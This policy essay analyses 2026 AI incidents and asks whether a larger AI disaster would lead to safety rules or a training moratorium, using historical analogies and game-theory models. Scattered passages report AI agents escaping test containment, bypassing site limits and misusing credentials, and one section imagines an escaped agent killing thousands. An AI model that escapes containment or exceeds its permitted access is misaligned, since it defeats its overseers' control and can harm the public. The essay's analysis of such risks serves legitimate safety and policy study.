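Anthropic paused parts of its work after its cybersecurity incidents, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, these include a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October report. This restricted the evaluations without ending them, though tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves there.

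### The petition and Amodei's essay

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At one count it had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to stop. The statement warned that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and did not mention Hugging Face.

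The signatories want governments involved because they think a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If every laboratory slowed down, all of them might be safer and none would lose its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, so the petition was not simply a revolt by staff. OpenAI's two pauses suggest that a company can stop alone for days or weeks without falling behind, but they are little evidence about pauses of months or years.

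*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the most influential call for a slowdown, came on September 12 from Anthropic's chief executive. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents could do. He conceded that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

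Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
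3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right." Anthropic buys a great deal of data center capacity from Musk (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

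Companies acted on the first step within weeks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff members had employee-like access, and that the company could require narrow redactions but not veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups.

Critics questioned Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay made a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with the warning about a commercial race but asked whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that hold its rivals back. That is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, though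 it doesn't make the warning false, and Amodei's plan would slow Anthropic too.

Agreeing to slow down also carries a legal risk, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

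A government order would avoid this problem, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. A company can also pause alone without breaking competition law. The suit therefore mainly threatens a moratorium that companies organize among themselves, which Amodei's second step would come closest to.

### The White House accord, Anthropic's bill and California's suit

In late September, President Trump rejected a government slowdown of AI. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop a country that was leading China by a lot. That week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI.

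On September 29 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

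Voluntary commitments have failed before, as when the FAA relied on them to fix the DC-10's cargo door. But an auditor who reports publicly could pressure a company even without legal force, and the standards could later become the basis for a law.

On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a law that would require testing of the most advanced models and give the government "power to block" those that proved unsafe. The company then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise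 and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The court requirement would make this power much weaker than those regulators have in older industries. Mine inspectors can clear a dangerous mine on the spot, and the FAA grounded the MD-11 before investigators had settled on a cause. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to prove their case about a kind of model that nobody had seen before. After the Hugging Face attack, a government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe might have struggled to block any model, since the damage was small.

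The requirement protects companies from careless or political decisions, which are a real danger. In 2010, for example, a judge found that the government had not justified its first drilling moratorium. But courts can also review an order after it takes effect, as they did in the Gulf, and a temporary order while the case continued would limit the harm from a mistake in either direction.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit addresses past harm, but a win would give other developers a stronger financial reason to contain their agents, even if no legislature passes a rule.

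### Where the responses fall on the scale

The table sorts the responses on the scale used for the older industries, where only a binding requirement counts as a safety rule.

| Response | Who decided | Status in early December 2026 | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | The company | Two weeks from late July; six days from September 25 | Partial halts, but voluntary |
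| Anthropic's suspension of live web access in internal evaluations | The company | Announced in October | Partial halt, but voluntary |
| Outside evaluators inside the laboratories | The companies | Agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI | Weaker than a safety rule |
| White House accord | The government and companies | Auditors due December 31, standards due January 31 | Weaker than a safety rule |
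| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, if it passes | A draft under revision | Safety rule, with a partial halt of one model if a court agrees |
| California's suit | A state government | Filed November 16 | Neither a rule nor a halt |

The official measures in the table are milder than those that followed most of the older disasters. None of them stops the training or use of AI, and the two that could become binding are a bill Congress has not passed and a lawsuit no court has decided. The only activities that stopped were ones that companies could stop without taking anything from their customers.

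The companies' role is also unusual, because in 2026 the heads of competing AI companies asked for a slowdown in their own industry, though on terms they would help to write. Car manufacturers fought speed governors, and drilling suppliers went to court against the Gulf moratorium. Like the coal operators who supported uniform mining laws, AI companies have reason to want limits that bind their rivals too. Berkowitz doubts that companies with so much money at stake will restrain themselves if they are unsure their competitors will.

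### Why 2026 is a weak test

Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and the agents in the other incidents mostly misused websites, credentials or data. The response is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do after an AI disaster that killed hundreds of people, because an accident that does little harm seldom forces a government to consider a ban.

The incidents attracted attention, and Berkowitz describes a surge of public and congressional outrage in September. But other events also contributed to the debate, including the public resignation of an Anthropic employee who warned of catastrophe. It is hard to tell how much of the response the break-in caused, especially since the July petition was about automated research.

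The test is also weaker because the two most prominent proposals, the petition and Amodei's essay, asked for ways to slow development, not for a halt. The absence of a federal moratorium is therefore little evidence of how well the industry could have resisted one. Trump's refusal to slow down is better evidence, but it rested more on competition with China than on Americans' reliance on AI, which is still fairly shallow.

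Most of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI was still disclosing summer incidents in late September. Unlike an airliner crash, an agent's unauthorized visit to a website may go unnoticed for months. Other developers may have had incidents that they have not found or reported.

The response is also only a few months old. Congress passed the coal mine act 13 months after the Farmington explosion, and EPA issued its rule on chemical accidents more than 11 years after Bhopal. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and the accord's first deadline was weeks away.

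## Would a larger AI disaster bring rules or a moratorium?

The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and the only halts that followed were voluntary halts by the companies. A disaster that killed hundreds of people would put governments under far more pressure to act, and some people in the industry seem to think they won't act without one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of one AI company privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate," according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning in AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note to World*. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell tells the same story and adds that in the worse case governments never step in.

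The remark is secondhand, and the comparison does not show what governments would do. After Chernobyl, most countries kept their reactors, but Italy closed its own.

### Why rules are the likelier response

Ordering companies to switch off their AI models would take a tool away from most American adults under 65, and the investors and builders who would lose money are well placed to lobby against it. Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to fight restrictions, perhaps by using their own systems to sway public opinion, and cites one company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site attacking its critics. The paper, *The Closing Window*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI.

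People also find it easier to blame a disaster on a criminal, a careless customer or a single company than on a whole technology. French officials blamed Chernobyl on Soviet mismanagement, and rival AI developers could say much the same about whichever company had the accident. The natural response is then to prosecute the user and tighten safeguards, or to withdraw the one model that the public blames.

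Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expect AI developers to respond to a disaster by proposing better AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could then argue that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say a smarter model would have detected the trick.

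Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, after it found hackers using Claude to run most of an attack automatically. It said the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers "also make it crucial for cyber defense." *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post by supporters of a halt, quotes this statement as a sign of how companies would respond to worse attacks. The argument serves Anthropic's interests but may be right. Attackers can already download capable models, so a halt that kept better ones from defenders could leave hospitals and power companies more exposed.

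Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is Covid. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* estimates that the pandemic killed between 15 and 35 million people, and scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a leak should have ended gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Few scientists do this work, and in their view it has brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 it was continuing in most of the world with few restrictions, although they note that the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

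If this account is right, a technology can survive a disaster without being entrenched. But nobody has established that the research caused Covid, and governments rarely halt an activity on suspicion alone. The United States has also acted on much smaller scares, pausing funding for some of this research in 2014 after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It lifted the pause in 2017. For AI, the example mainly suggests that a disaster of uncertain origin would change little.

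### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

One might expect developers to slow down by themselves if a disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. In this model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The version below assumes that the winner takes the whole prize:

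- *V* is the value of the prize.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying the AI.
- *q* is the chance that the AI turns out to be safe.
- *D* is the loss each rival suffers if it does not.

On average, the leader receives q × V − (1 − q) × D − I. The follower gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, so it receives −(1 − q) × D on average. Leading is better when the first amount is larger. The term (1 − q) × D appears in both amounts and cancels, leaving the condition V > I / q, which does not depend on the size of the disaster.

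A careful developer with no rival would deploy only if its whole expected payoff were positive, which requires V > (I + (1 − q) × D) / q. The table uses invented numbers, including a deployment cost of 10 and a 0.8 chance of safety. The last column includes both rivals' losses.

| Loss to each rival (D) | Prize at which leading beats following | Prize at which the leader expects to gain | Prize at which the two rivals together expect to gain |
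|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region," where rivals deploy an AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. The gap grows as the possible disaster gets worse. A smaller disaster that alarmed everybody would raise the rivals' estimates of D without changing the point at which they race. It could even make them race sooner if each trusted its own AI more than the other's. Suppose each believes its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and the other's only 0.75. When D is 100, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile falls from 12.5 to 6.25, because going first also prevents what each believes would be a riskier launch.

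The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Tan acknowledges that the rivals' losses may differ in practice. When they do, only the loss common to both cancels. If the disaster would cost the leader 100 and the follower 60, the leader needs a prize of 22.5 instead of 12.5 before it will race.

Human extinction would destroy both competing developers, but smaller disasters hurt one more than the other. A company whose AI agent blacked out a city would face lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps an order to stop, while its rival might gain business. These uneven losses give developers a reason to be careful that the basic model leaves out, but they can also make a developer quicker to deploy if it expects to suffer less than its competitor.

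The comparison also assumes that if one side waits, the other goes ahead. With a prize of 20 and a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so leading is better. But if neither deploys, neither loses anything, so each would wait if it could be sure that the other would. In a 2025 RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas the present race is already under way.

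The rivals' problem is therefore partly a lack of trust. A government can solve that for companies on its own territory by ordering all of them to stop, but countries would need inspections. Tan thinks inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from success, but that near the end a country could learn from them that it was about to lose and deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A developer could be required to deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Rivals could also agree to share the prize. In the example with a loss of 100, promising the follower 40% raises the minimum prize that makes racing worthwhile from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for both together. Some sharing may happen anyway, because several companies now sell capable AI and a new release does not leave the others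 with nothing. Both remedies let development continue under conditions, so a disaster that led to them would bring safety rules, not a moratorium.

### Why a moratorium is still possible

Some supporters of a halt say that coal mines and airliners are the wrong comparison because a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the politicians who failed to prevent it. They argue that leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. After the Second World War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

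But the two countries could not agree on terms, and each went on to build thousands of warheads. They accepted inspections of each other's nuclear sites only decades later. Barnett cites the monitoring under the START treaties as a precedent for AI. A disaster that killed a thousand people also would not prove that a later one could kill everyone, so leaders who doubted this beforehand could reasonably still doubt it.

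A stronger argument is that governments can stop the training of new models without taking existing ones from users, just as motorists could keep driving during the Gulf drilling halt. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would forbid training that used more than a set amount of computing, gather AI chips in monitored data centers and let rival countries check compliance. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

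The plan works only as long as nobody has already trained a model that is too dangerous to use. A model able to do AI research could help design its successors without another large training run. Its files would fit on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Training that needed 100,000 chips would need about 3,700 after three years at the slower rate, and less than one at the faster rate. A halt lasting more than a few months would therefore have to restrict research as well, and restricting research is much more intrusive than idling 33 drilling rigs.

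A halt might also last longer than an aircraft grounding because nobody could find the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose crew died in a fire in 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

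After accidents like those of 2026, a regulator could accept better containment as a repair without understanding the model. METR's investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning, which gave them more evidence than wreckage would, and OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used to escape. In the Gulf of Mexico, companies got drilling permits once they showed they could cap a blowout, although blowouts remained possible. Yet an OpenAI agent escaped again in September by another route, so a regulator who demanded proof of containment might wait a long time for it.

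Whether a halt begins may depend more on who is ready to ask for one. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that pauses and limits on deployment may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

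Supporters of a halt have begun preparing for one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "Off Switch," meaning the laws, institutions and chip monitoring that would let governments stop AI development when they chose to. Germany had a nuclear phase-out law before Fukushima, but no large country has an equivalent for AI, and the best-known proposals of 2026 were to slow AI development rather than stop it.

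### Three possible disasters

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions a disaster must meet before it leads governments to restrain AI. People must feel its effects suddenly and unexpectedly, and believe that AI caused it. They must also turn against AI rather than ask for more of it, and a workable policy must be ready. The table applies these conditions, and the explanations drawn from older industries, to three hypothetical disasters.

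| | Fraud wave | Infrastructure failure | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Over a year, criminals use AI to imitate relatives and banks, and empty a million accounts | A cyberattack run by AI agents cuts power to several states for a week in winter, and hundreds die | A model under test escapes, copies itself and disrupts hospitals, killing several thousand people |
| Is it sudden? | No | Yes | Yes |
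| Who gets the blame? | Criminals, banks and phone companies | A foreign government or the utilities | The developer |
| What could a government stop? | Voice-copying services | AI agents in control rooms | Training and testing of stronger models |
| Who would lose from that? | Few people | Utilities, which would need more staff | Developers and investors |
| Would more AI look like the remedy? | Yes, to detect fraud | Yes, to defend networks | Much less |

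**A fraud wave** would almost certainly bring safety rules. Like car crashes, it would harm people one at a time, and no single day would force legislators to act. Banks might have to delay unusual payments and refund victims, and AI companies might have to label artificial voices. A moratorium on training would do little good, because the criminals would be using existing models. A government would probably halt, at most, a particular product, such as a service that copies voices without permission.

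**An infrastructure failure** would be sudden, but people might not see it as an AI disaster. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 damaged no equipment, but it caused fuel shortages in the southeastern United States and prompted a White House response. Federal officials then ordered pipeline companies to report attacks and improve their defenses, and the pipelines kept operating.

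A deadly blackout would probably lead to similar rules on a larger scale. If a hostile country were responsible, the public's anger would fall mostly on that country, and the military would want better AI. If a utility's own AI agent had caused the failure by mistake, regulators would probably ban such agents from control rooms until they were certified, provided that human operators could still take over. Rules are a fairly safe prediction in either case. The temporary ban is less certain because it depends on what investigators find, and a general moratorium on training is unlikely.

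**An escaped agent that killed thousands** is the most likely of the three to bring a moratorium. The developer would be the obvious culprit, and a government could stop the activity that caused the deaths while ChatGPT and its rivals kept working. Governments would also have reason to act at once, since copies of the agent might still be running and nobody could rule out a second escape. The Gulf halt began in similar circumstances, when oil was still flowing and there was no proven way to stop another blowout.

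An American halt to at least some frontier training would be more likely than not in those circumstances, but it would probably last only months. Investors and developers would accept strict containment rules to end it, as airlines and oil companies did in their own industries. Other companies would argue that only the one responsible should stop. Competition with China, the main reason President Trump gave in September for rejecting a slowdown, would remain after the deaths. And if the agent came from a Chinese laboratory, American politicians might call for faster development at home.

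A lasting halt would need an agreement between the two countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which a warning shot persuades both governments to limit training runs slightly or halt them completely. In the story, each would like to stop but fears that the other will race ahead, which is the trust problem in Tan's model. Such an agreement seems unlikely soon after a disaster unless diplomats have already worked on inspections.

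This last forecast is the least certain of the three, because no government has faced a similar event. Investigators might take weeks to find the cause, and hospitals might at first blame power cuts or faulty software. *Warning Shots*, an essay on public reactions to disasters, suggests that people may no longer respond to a shock as they once did, partly because the quality of public information has declined. Many people might never accept that an AI had acted without a human behind it.

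### What would be wise

What governments should do may differ from what they would probably do. A fraud wave, however large, would be a poor reason to stop training new models, but the danger from an escaped agent could justify a long halt, even if investors forced governments to end it early. Under the simple model of rules and bans, even a small yearly chance of such a disaster could justify stopping training, because the possible loss is enormous and halting training would, at least at first, cause much smaller losses than halting use. Nobody knows whether the chance is large enough to justify a halt.

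Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly a society should adopt a technology whose danger it does not yet know. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may prove very harmful (a disaster), in which case some of the sectors that have already switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so waiting provides information.

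The best policy is therefore to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

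If the technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a faster-growing technology warrants more caution because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. The long-run benefits are also so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But when the possible damage is small, faster growth favors quicker adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too fast because they ignore part of the harm to others. A government can improve on this by temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most damage and letting the other sectors choose. Applied to AI, this would favor keeping agents out of power-grid control rooms before an accident happens. Utilities would also have a reason to keep people who can run the grid by hand, because the model's worst losses come from sectors that cannot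 go back to the old technology.

The model does not settle the question of a training moratorium, because it covers only the use of a technology and includes no rival country. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may learn mostly by using AI, in which case slow adoption would also slow the learning. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

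Waiting for a disaster before preparing for a halt is harder to defend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that, if training keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on consumer computers, and monitoring data centers will not be enough. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now, develop ways to tell training from other uses, and require developers to report dangerous abilities. Governments could do all this without stopping any training, and it would preserve the option of a halt after a disaster, which they might otherwise lose.

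Preparation has drawbacks too. Inspectors who can see what every large data center is doing could help an authoritarian government. Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt, think it would leave a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control, but a moderate risk of locking in a bad political order. They also list slower benefits from AI as a drawback. Tan calls the benefits lost through delay finite and recoverable, which is true of economic growth but not of the lives of patients who die before a treatment arrives.
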